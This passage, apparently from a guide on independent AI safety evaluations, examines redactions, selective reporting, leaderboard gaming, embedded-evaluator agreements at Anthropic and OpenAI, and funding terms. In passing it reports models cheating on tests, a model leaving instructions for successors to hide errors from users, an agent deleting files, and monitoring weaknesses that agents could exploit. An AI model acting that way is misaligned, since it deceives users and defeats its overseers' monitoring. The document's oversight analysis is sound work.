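METR wrote that the published report lacks a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that METR hadn't marked each removal. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a company's AI agents sometimes ignore instructions, and the company removes a description of an agent deleting a colleague's files. The conclusion stays in the report and is still accurate, but fewer readers will remember it or understand how serious the behavior is.

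METR sent the companies a draft of that report a week before publication as a courtesy, and did not ask for their approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. A company whose approval is required can delay a report by not responding, while one that can only comment has to persuade the evaluator to change it. The word "reviewed" could describe either arrangement, so readers should check whether the report says the company commented on it or approved it.

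An evaluator can also judge redactions even when it isn't free to reveal the redacted text. In 2025, METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic showed METR the passages it planned to withhold from the public, and METR commented on whether withholding them was reasonable.

### A 61-page report and a public summary

METR and Redwood Research accepted tighter terms for an exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

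OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. The two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose those redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

OpenAI had a good reason to keep the full report private, because people or AI agents could use it to evade the monitoring. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the evaluators also said the pilot wasn't meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

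The ban on disclosing redactions is harder to justify on security grounds. A sentence such as "OpenAI removed three passages, all describing how to repeat an attack" would not help an attacker. Without it, readers can't tell whether OpenAI left the summary alone or removed its most serious finding. OpenAI didn't suppress all the bad news, since the published summary did reveal that the researchers had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the ones affecting its deployed safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

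The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. The delay gave OpenAI time to make repairs, which is a normal reason to wait in computer security. But anyone who wanted to know in September how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents could not yet use the findings.

### Comparing the system card with the original

A developer's summary in the system card can be accurate and still leave out what matters most.

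A summary of METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol could easily mislead, because the estimate depended on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. When METR counted them as failures, it estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

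A developer could truthfully write that METR had "estimated 11.3 hours using its standard method". Readers would see a precise number without learning that METR didn't trust it. They also wouldn't learn about the cheating, which may be more relevant to safety than the number.

A reader can check a summary against the evaluator's report by comparing the model version, the test conditions, the range of uncertainty and the evaluator's main reservation. Sometimes the summary is the better source. When a reader asked which version of GPT-5 METR had tested, Sato replied that OpenAI's system card was clearer on this than METR's report.

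If the evaluator has published nothing, a reader can at least look for a quotation that the evaluator approved. A summary such as "external testers found no significant concerns" has little value without the testers' names, because readers can't ask them whether the summary is fair.

### Which evaluations the developer mentions

A developer may also leave an entire evaluation out of the system card. A count based on the cards, such as the one in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, then won't include it either.

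Evaluators' own lists provide a partial check on what a report leaves out. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR model evaluation reports, from the first work on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR marks 12 of them "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". Those three all cover models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one also covers Alibaba's Qwen models. A reader can look up each partnership in the corresponding system card.

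The check works only for evaluations that METR was able to publish. METR's list has no report on GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, and a reader can't tell whether METR tested them, because the list would look the same if a developer had blocked the evaluation or if it had never happened.

### Twenty-seven private versions

A developer can also select results within a single test by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking in which users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ranking measures which answers people prefer, not whether a model is safe.

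"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before a public release and withdraw scores they didn't like. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Suppose all 27 of Meta's versions were equally good, and their measured scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score would then be about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, and testing is a sensible way to choose the best one. But the highest score still includes some luck, and the developer could remove most of it by testing the chosen version again and publishing only the new result.

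*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that some companies received much more data from the Arena than others. The researchers conservatively estimated that even limited extra data could raise a model's score on ArenaHard, a related test, by up to 112%, for example from 20 to about 42. A developer who uses the data this way is adapting the model to the test, which is a separate problem from picking the best score.

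LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that all developers were welcome to submit models, and that the ranking wasn't unfair just because one company chose to submit more than another. It also argued that it made no sense to show scores for unreleased models that the public couldn't try. The first argument answers a rival developer's complaint, but it doesn't help a reader who sees one score and doesn't know that there were 26 others.

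### Three evaluators and one clean report

A developer can gain the same advantage by hiring several evaluators. Suppose a model has a fault, and each of three independent evaluators has a 60% chance of detecting it. If the developer hires one, it gets a clean report 40% of the time.

Suppose a developer hires three evaluators, each with an independent 60% chance of detecting a fault in its model, and may cite whichever reports it likes. All three will detect the fault about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The other 78% of the time, the developer will have at least one report that misses the fault, even if every evaluator works honestly and nobody alters a report.

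| Evaluators that detect the fault | Probability | What the developer can cite if it may choose | What readers see if all three publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.4% | A clean report | Three clean reports |
| One | 28.8% | A clean report | One warning and two clean reports |
| Two | 43.2% | A clean report | Two warnings and one clean report |
| All three | 21.6% | No clean report | Three warnings |

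If all three evaluators publish, readers see at least one warning 93.6% of the time, compared with 60% for a single evaluator that publishes. If the developer chooses which report to make public, readers see a warning at most 22% of the time, which leaves them much worse informed than a single published evaluation would.

A clean report should also reassure readers less if the developer selected it from several. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the fault, and evaluators never report a fault that isn't there. After a clean report from the only evaluator hired, the reader should lower that estimate to 29%. If the developer picked the report from three, the estimate should fall only to 44%. If all three reports were clean, it should fall to 6%.

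The example assumes that the evaluators miss faults independently. If they all use the same questions, they will tend to miss the same faults. The developer then gains less from hiring several evaluators and choosing among their results, and the public gains less protection when all three publish.

Evaluators can raise false alarms. If three evaluators each independently had a 5% chance of reporting a fault in a sound model, the developer would face at least one false warning about 14% of the time. The risk of a false alarm is a fair reason to publish a reply or ask for a repeat test, but it doesn't justify leaving out the warning.

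### Registering every evaluation in advance

Registering safety evaluations in advance would take away the developer's freedom to choose which results to report. Medicine has used advance registration for years to stop drug companies from publishing only their successful trials.

1. Before the evaluator receives the model, it files an entry with an independent registrar. The entry gives the evaluator's name, the developer, the model version, the question and the planned tests.
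2. If the developer sends another version or the evaluator changes the plan, the evaluator adds this to the entry and keeps the original text.
3. When the model is released, or on a fixed date if it never is, the registrar makes the entry public.
4. The evaluator closes the entry with its results, or with a statement that the work stopped and why.

In the example, readers would find three entries for the model. The developer could still quote the clean report in its system card, but readers could see that two other evaluators had tested the model and look up what they found. The fault would stay off the record only if all three evaluators missed it. The chance of that is 6.4%, compared with a 78% chance that at least one of them produces a clean report.

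Registering evaluations works only if there is also a duty to report their results. Otherwise readers can't tell what an empty entry means, since it might conceal a warning or the evaluator might have run out of time. A short statement from the evaluator, which the developer can't veto, would usually clear up which it was.

Developers could reasonably object that a public entry would reveal an unreleased model to competitors, so the registrar would keep entries sealed until release. A fixed opening date also matters, because otherwise a developer that cancelled a launch after an alarming result could keep the entry sealed forever while using the model internally.

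Evaluators could prove when they wrote an entry, without revealing it, by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the text. This is a short code that anyone can recompute from the original, and changing even one word would produce a different code. But a fingerprint wouldn't force anyone to reveal the entry, so the registrar would still need to hold a copy.

A developer might try to get around the register by asking for informal trials first and then registering only the evaluators who seemed likely to be lenient. The duty to register should therefore begin when an evaluator gets access to the model, whatever the parties call the work. Each version of the model should also need its own entry, or a developer could test 27 versions under one. Registration would not reveal what a developer had redacted from a report or cover the developer's internal tests.

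Until such a register exists, a reader can ask the developer to confirm that its system card lists every outside evaluation that began before release, and ask evaluators whether they have tested the model without publishing the results. A commenter on the FrontierMath post suggested letting organisations answer questions about undisclosed funders with "yes", "no" or "can't reply", and the same answers would work here. An evaluator that says "no" about some models and "can't reply" about others reveals which ones it tested, so an evaluator bound to strict secrecy may have to say "can't reply" every time. The developer doesn't have this problem, because it can release the evaluator from its promise of secrecy.

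## Reading the embedded evaluation agreements of 2026

Most of the evaluations described so far took place outside the developer, often in the last days before a launch. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside evaluators whose staff work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. The checks on money, people, access and reporting apply to these agreements too, with quite different results for each one.

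### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that in the essay he pledged to let independent observers evaluate Anthropic's most powerful models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says he promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal company systems.

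Anthropic explained its version six days later in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Evaluators with access "comparable to an employee's" would observe models during training, follow the decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to staff. This is clearer than Altman's phrase but still imprecise, because a security engineer, a lawyer and a researcher who trains models can each open systems that the others can't. METR proposed a more exact standard in October. In a passage that Mother Jones quotes, it wrote that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the code and infrastructure access of an employee "studying similar questions".

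Even that measure leaves out how employees get information. An employee can search for a document without explaining why, ask someone on another team a question, and return to the subject a month later. An outsider who has to request each file may get the same files, but only if she already knows they exist. Employee-like access also doesn't determine what an outsider can publish, since an employee may see nearly everything and publish none of it.

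### Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developer intends.

Anthropic pays for this work directly, citing its "importance and urgency", but wrote in the same announcement that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Acknowledging that the client-pays arrangement should be replaced is more candid than defending it, but Anthropic set no date for the change.

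Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, or about $200 million a year. Anthropic's fee can't be inferred from this figure. Accenture's share matters more for its independence. After investing that much, the firm will want to sell evaluations to other developers, who will have seen how it treated Anthropic. On the other hand, Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it could survive losing Anthropic as a client far more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its access to models.

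Accenture's other business with Anthropic, the company it evaluates, is a bigger problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also has the deal to promote Anthropic's products to its own clients. Because its programmers rely on Claude Code, Accenture has good reason to look for faults in it, but much less reason to publish them while it is selling the same technology to others.

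On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, called in a public letter for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They asked that no leading AI company own or govern the evaluators, that the evaluators have no other significant business with these companies, and that no payment to them depend on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition, but nothing suggests that it fails the others.

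Anthropic wrote that it was still working out many details, and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Its deal with Accenture is non-exclusive, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* notes, and Accenture expects to work with other developers in the same way. CNBC reported that Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to pilot "elements" of embedded evaluation with their own money. Anthropic planned to announce other evaluators within weeks, according to ITPro.

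### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators are Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire.

Apollo Research has the longest stated engagement. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment and controls or those of its successors. This is a practical concern, since OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

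The six Apollo researchers embedded at OpenAI for four months will have roughly 500 working days between them. METR's team of three had at most 18 at OpenAI's offices when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Apollo will also get material that outsiders rarely see. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists code, datasets, records of training runs with the model's reasoning and rewards, and the ability to question checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, though it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

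Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs on its models after training catch problems such as deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's privileged access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning, a large number of transcripts, and OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing, on-site devices and workspace.

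Six weeks is longer than the 20 business days that AEF-1 suggests, but the pilot starts in early December, so the holidays will probably take up some of that time. If OpenAI needs a week to answer each request for more access, Transluce will have time for very few rounds of requests.

METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR sets its own priorities for this work, and it can test checkpoints, read training records and examine what OpenAI's monitors flagged. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a second assessment, which would examine the monitors themselves and follow the stress test METR and Redwood did over the summer. The two sides have agreed to this assessment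 only provisionally.

This gives METR real freedom to search, but only within the largest run. That run is a sensible choice if the most capable models pose the greatest danger. Misbehaviour in a smaller run, or in a model assembled from several runs, would be out of scope. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the work is less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will use its own platform to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. Helping a developer fix its model may do more for safety than another critical report, but Goodfire's work is not a fourth independent opinion on whether OpenAI's models are safe.

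Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If accurate, the report suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it also means that the developer under evaluation has been a possible buyer of its evaluator, a conflict of interest that a list of fees wouldn't show.

Apollo has also worked with OpenAI before, including on a stress test of training methods meant to stop models from scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own). It will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming. This experience makes it one of the best-qualified groups for the job, but its staff may be slow to question an approach they have already studied with OpenAI's researchers. Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, which raises the question of whether OpenAI is a customer.

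The agreements were still plans when Mowshowitz reviewed them on 28 November. Transluce had yet to start, and Apollo had not given a start date. Outside work at Anthropic has moved faster, and on 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI with little human help. NPR doesn't describe the assessment as the work of an embedded team, so it isn't yet evidence of how well embedding works.

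### The terms side by side

In this table, "general protocol" means OpenAI's announcement has rules on the subject for its embedded assessments as a group. "Unconfirmed" marks a term a reader would need to confirm with the developer or evaluator. "Open" marks what Anthropic was still working out in September.

| Term | Accenture (at Anthropic) | Apollo | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
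| Payment | Anthropic pays | Unconfirmed | No fee; free computing and workspace | No fee, by METR's general policy | Unconfirmed |
| Developer approves evaluator's staff | Open | Unconfirmed | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Scope | Red-teaming, alignment, safeguards | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's own alignment tests | One large training run; second assessment provisional | Monitoring and debugging training |
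| Employee interviews | Direct, in principle | Staff whom OpenAI selects | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Redaction | Open | On request, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | On request, for any non-public information | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Results on internal-only models | Open | Unconfirmed | Transluce can't publish them | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
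| Attestation | Open | Needed for what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | General protocol | General protocol | General protocol |
| Dispute route | Open | General protocol | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | General protocol | General protocol |
| Meta-transparency | Open | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The redaction terms for Apollo and Transluce look alike but could work quite differently. OpenAI agreed not to ask Apollo to remove something only because it is unfavourable. Transluce's announcement contains no such limit, and says OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so that phrase could cover almost any evidence. An evaluator negotiating its own agreement should ask for Apollo's wording.

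OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who will work on site. It can screen them for security or confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest, all fair reasons to reject someone. Transluce could guard against misuse of this approval power by reporting how many people it proposed and how many OpenAI rejected.

Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and, through them or directly, to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, so its members can't later claim they weren't told about a problem, even if the public never hears of it. But the executives and the committee are both part of OpenAI's own structure, and nobody outside it can overrule a refusal.

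The ban on publishing results from internal-only models may be the most important term in the table. If a developer tests a new model, finds that it won't stay within its instructions, and decides not to release it, the results stay secret. Yet the developer's staff might go on using the model to write code or train its successor. This situation is plausible, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* appeared alongside a headline about OpenAI's decision not to release its next Astra model because of safety worries. It is unclear from Transluce's announcement whether Transluce could publish its results if OpenAI later released the model.

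Developers have a reason for some secrecy, because competitors would like to know what an unreleased model can do. But hiding the model's name and scores would be enough. A rival would learn very little from a sentence such as "one internal model concealed its errors in a test that OpenAI's monitors missed."

The division of work among the evaluators also leaves a gap. Apollo examines subversion, METR one training run, and Transluce the quality of OpenAI's tests, but at first none of them will examine how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether to launch a model. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Transluce plans to study this in 2027. Until then, OpenAI could run excellent tests and disregard the results, and none of the four evaluators would have been asked to check.

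### How attestation works

Attestation is a developer's formal confirmation of something its employees told an evaluator. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week because it slowed down training. Apollo would first look for logs that show the gap. If it finds them, it can report the gap without relying on her statement, subject to redaction. Otherwise, it would ask OpenAI to attest to what she said, and it can publish the fact if OpenAI agrees. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that it asked for an attestation and didn't get one, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

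The rule has advantages for both sides. Employees can be wrong, especially about another team's work, and OpenAI shouldn't have to answer in public for every casual remark. A formal confirmation is also harder to disown, because if it were false, OpenAI would have made a false statement in its own name, which is more serious than an employee's mistake.

But OpenAI learns from a request for attestation that somebody talked. Apollo may interview only staff whom OpenAI has authorised, so a manager who reads the request might guess who it was. According to NPR, if an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The channel is therefore nearly useless to anyone who wants to report a problem without their employer knowing. After the October dismissals, many employees would presumably rather not take the risk.

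Apollo could protect its sources to some extent by searching for records before it asks for an attestation. It could also submit requests from many interviews together, along with a few questions whose answers it already knows. Reporting how many attestations were requested, granted and declined would show readers how often the rule was an obstacle.

### What meta-transparency can reveal

Meta-transparency is an evaluator's right to publish the conditions and limits of its work, including what the developer refused or redacted. Apollo calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. Transluce promises to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, and it will document its conditions using AEF-1. These terms are a clear improvement on the summer exercise, after which METR and Redwood had no right to disclose OpenAI's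 redactions.

The right is most useful for showing what a conclusion covers. Suppose an evaluator writes that it found no sign of subversion in training. With meta-transparency, it can add that it asked for the records of 12 training runs and received nine, that the missing three were the most recent, and that the developer gave security as its reason. Readers then know that the finding doesn't cover those three runs. Without that disclosure, they would probably assume that it covers every run.

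Reporting refusals publicly may also change what the developer does. A manager who knows a refusal will appear in a public report has to consider how it will look, and may decide it is easier to hand over the records.

A refusal can be weak evidence of a problem, depending on how often the developer refuses harmless requests. For example, a reader might think there is a 10% chance that certain records would reveal a serious fault, and a 60% chance that the developer would refuse to share them if they did.

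| How often the developer refuses when the records are harmless | Chance of a serious fault after a refusal |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 57% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 60% | 10% |

In the second row, out of 100 such cases, the developer would refuse 6 of the 10 requests for damaging records and 18 of the 90 requests for harmless ones, so 6 of the 24 refusals (25%) would hide a fault. In the last row, the developer refuses both kinds equally often, so a refusal is no evidence of whether the records are damaging.

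If OpenAI keeps the promise in its agreement with Apollo not to withhold information because it is unfavourable, its refusals should reveal little about what the records contain. A reader who trusts the promise should treat a refusal as a gap in the evidence rather than a sign of guilt, while one who doubts it has reason to be more suspicious, especially if OpenAI refuses one request after granting fifty others. A count of all requests is therefore much more useful than a note that OpenAI declined "some" of them.

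Readers can't learn from meta-transparency how serious the withheld material is. "OpenAI redacted evidence that supports our second conclusion" could refer to a routine configuration file or to a transcript of a model sabotaging its own tests. Readers also can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusion as well as the evaluator thinks it does. They have to trust the evaluator, so all the earlier questions about its money and staff apply here too.

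Meta-transparency doesn't help with records that the evaluator didn't know to request. If the developer keeps a list of incidents that no evaluator has heard of, no refusal will appear in the report, because nobody asked for the list. Outsiders usually learn that such lists exist through informal conversations, so restrictions on interviews also weaken meta-transparency.

Finally, the evaluator has to be willing to use its right to disclose redactions. Transluce can disclose those that "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions, but it will have to judge which ones did. An evaluator hoping for a larger follow-up in 2027 might set a high bar for contesting redactions, as METR did in its report on four companies. Publishing the full list of requests and redactions by category would be safer, because nobody would have to decide whether a particular one is worth a dispute.

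### The case against the pilots

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's agreements fall far short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees on the narrow point that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees point out what an outsider has missed. She also objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

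In the Hugging Face investigation, METR at first depended on what OpenAI selected for it. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's Slack could instead search the messages for terms such as "monitor" and "switched off". But a company's messages contain medical details, legal advice and gossip, and few employees would write freely if outsiders could read everything. OpenAI could give evaluators access to the channels of the teams they are assessing but not to private messages, which would meet most of Von Arx's objection.

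Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for having the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and for giving each of them different terms. It discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its account of the terms largely matches those the evaluators published. Terms can reasonably differ, since a study of training records needs different access from a review of test quality, but the differences make it harder for evaluators to resist a bad clause together. If all four had insisted on Apollo's limit on redactions, OpenAI would have had to refuse it openly or grant it to everyone.

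Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers have also called the conditions unacceptable. Their view deserves attention because they know which internal systems hold the most useful evidence. Some of OpenAI's former researchers are in a dispute with the company, so specific objections that others can check are more reliable than their overall verdict.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But he notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge. He reads this as a retreat from the pledge, though he hopes he is wrong.

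OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the evaluators are getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

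The lack of standards is a good explanation for starting small, since neither side has done this before and a leak during the first pilot could end the programme. It is a weaker explanation for breaking with the pledge, because Altman knew in September that there were no standards and promised employee-like access anyway. Some of the missing terms also don't need a new standard, because AEF-1 already covers the conditions of outside evaluations and METR had published a detailed proposal a month before OpenAI signed.

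OpenAI may also have had legal reasons for caution. California sued the company that same week, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. The lawsuit gives OpenAI a reason to show that it lets outside evaluators in, but also a reason to watch closely what they write, since the state's lawyers might ask for it. There is no evidence that the lawsuit affected the agreements, which the parties must have negotiated earlier, but it could affect how OpenAI uses its redaction rights.

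The 2027 agreements will better show whether these are really pilots, because readers can check whether OpenAI has lifted restrictions such as the approved list of employees or the ban on results from internal models. If the same restrictions are still there after two or three rounds, the "pilot" terms will in effect be permanent.

### Lessons from resident bank examiners

American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. These examiners have most of what the critics want for AI evaluators. They have a legal right to see the bank's records, the bank can't remove them, and their salaries don't depend on a contract with it. Their experience shows that problems can arise even with these protections.

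After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the bank's supervisors hadn't done more to prevent it. Beim's confidential 2009 report, which later became public, drew on interviews with the bank's staff. It described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks they oversaw and employees who were afraid to contradict their bosses. One interviewee claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

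One person's remark doesn't establish how fast capture works. But if three weeks can be enough, capture could also happen within Transluce's six weeks or Apollo's four months. The report also suggests that examiners with full access can still fail to press a bank on what they find.

The later dispute was over the judgement of one examiner, Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed hired in October 2011 and assigned to the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. According to Segarra, her superiors pressed her to change that finding, and the Fed dismissed her in May 2012 after she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings.

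The New York Fed denied her allegations and said it had fired her for her performance. Goldman said it did have a policy. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, without deciding whose account was true. The recordings capture colleagues discussing how hard to press Goldman over a deal that one of them considered legal but shady. They don't show whether her superiors were protecting Goldman or simply disagreed with a new examiner's reading of the rules.

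If Segarra's account is right, the pressure came from her own managers, not the bank. An evaluator's staff may likewise face more pressure from a director who wants to keep the developer's cooperation than from the developer itself. The evaluator can reduce this risk by letting team members publish dissents, or at least by recording who changed a finding and why.

Bank examiners' findings are normally secret, and the public heard about Segarra's only because she recorded her colleagues. Apollo and Transluce intend to publish the findings of their embedded evaluations. This is an important advantage because other researchers can challenge a weak conclusion, though each redaction makes that harder.

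Rotation is the usual remedy for examiners who grow too close to a bank. American regulators limit how long a lead examiner stays with one large bank, commonly to about five years. Rotation may limit friendships that take years to form, but it would do nothing about the deference that Beim's interviewee said sets in quickly.

Alternating between organisations can do more, because a second evaluator may expose the first one's leniency. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors examined in turn. Federal supervisors downgraded the banks' ratings nearly twice as often as state supervisors did. The schedule was fixed in advance, so differences between the banks can't easily explain this. The study doesn't prove which supervisors were right, but the alternation made it possible to see how much they differed.

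AI developers could adopt this by having Apollo and METR swap subjects every year, or by giving both the same sample of transcripts to score separately. The banks' schedule worked as a test because the banks couldn't choose who came next. OpenAI and Anthropic decide which evaluators return, so they could easily use rotation to drop a strict evaluator and call it good practice. The agreement should therefore fix the order of evaluators before the first one reports.

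## Making compute or funding conditional on evaluation

A contract can fix the order of evaluators and the timing of payments in advance. *Conditional release* means holding back money or computing power until a stated condition is met. The term covers two arrangements with nearly opposite effects on a developer's influence.

A *protected payment* is money or compute that the developer commits to the evaluator before the work begins and can't withhold because of the findings. This gives the evaluator less reason to please the developer. An *evaluation gate* makes something the developer wants, such as compute for its next training run, new investment or permission to release a model, conditional on an evaluation being finished or the model passing it. More then depends on the result, so the developer has more reason to influence it.

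### Protecting the evaluator's payment

Suppose a developer agrees to pay an evaluator $1 million, half on signing and half when it accepts the final report. The developer can delay the second payment by asking for another revision. An evaluator that needs the money for salaries might agree to softer wording, even if nobody makes a threat.

OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on an assessment's results, but the contract excerpts it published with that promise deal with publication and confidentiality, not payment. Readers can't see what triggers a payment or who decides that the work is complete. A developer could keep such a promise and still pay a critical evaluator late. An evaluator should ask for a payment trigger unrelated to the findings, such as delivery of the report by an agreed date.

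Payment that depends on results could also bias an evaluator against the developer. If an evaluator earned a bonus for every fault it found, it would have reason to exaggerate small ones.

| Arrangement | How it works | Threat it removes | Threat that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escrow | The developer deposits the fee with an outside agent, who pays when the report arrives | Withholding the fee over a bad result | No further contract |
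| Prepaid fee | The developer pays everything before testing | Late payment or non-payment | No further contract; a refund demand, if the contract allows one |
| Milestone grant | A funder pays in parts as the evaluator completes agreed steps | Cancelling the remaining money over an early finding | No renewal; delays, if a step needs the developer's help |
| Neutral compute | The evaluator buys computing power from a supplier with no stake in the result | Cutting off computing power during the work | No access to the next unreleased model |

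An escrow agent should check only that the report covers the agreed tests, because an agent who also judged its quality could be drawn into a dispute over the findings. The last milestone of a grant should be delivering the report to the funder rather than publishing it, because a developer that has to approve publication could block the final payment.

Compute from a neutral source is most useful for models that anyone can download and for the evaluator's own analysis. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model, so the best substitute in that case is a prepaid usage allowance that the developer can't cancel before the report comes out. The allowance might have to be large, since METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days.

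None of the four protects an evaluator from losing the next engagement. Suppose the evaluator with the $1 million fee hopes to earn the same amount in each of the next four years, and a harsh report would lower its chance of getting that work by 40 percentage points. The expected loss is $1.6 million, more than the entire fee in escrow. The developer could put several years' fees in escrow at once, but the problem would return near the end of the last contract. A more lasting solution is for someone other than the developer to assign the evaluator.

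### When the developer holds its own gate

A developer can receive compute or funding once an evaluation is finished, or only if its model passes. If finishing is enough, the developer has little reason to change the result, though it may choose the quickest and shallowest evaluation available. If the model has to pass, a bad result can deny the developer compute or funding, and much depends on who makes that decision.

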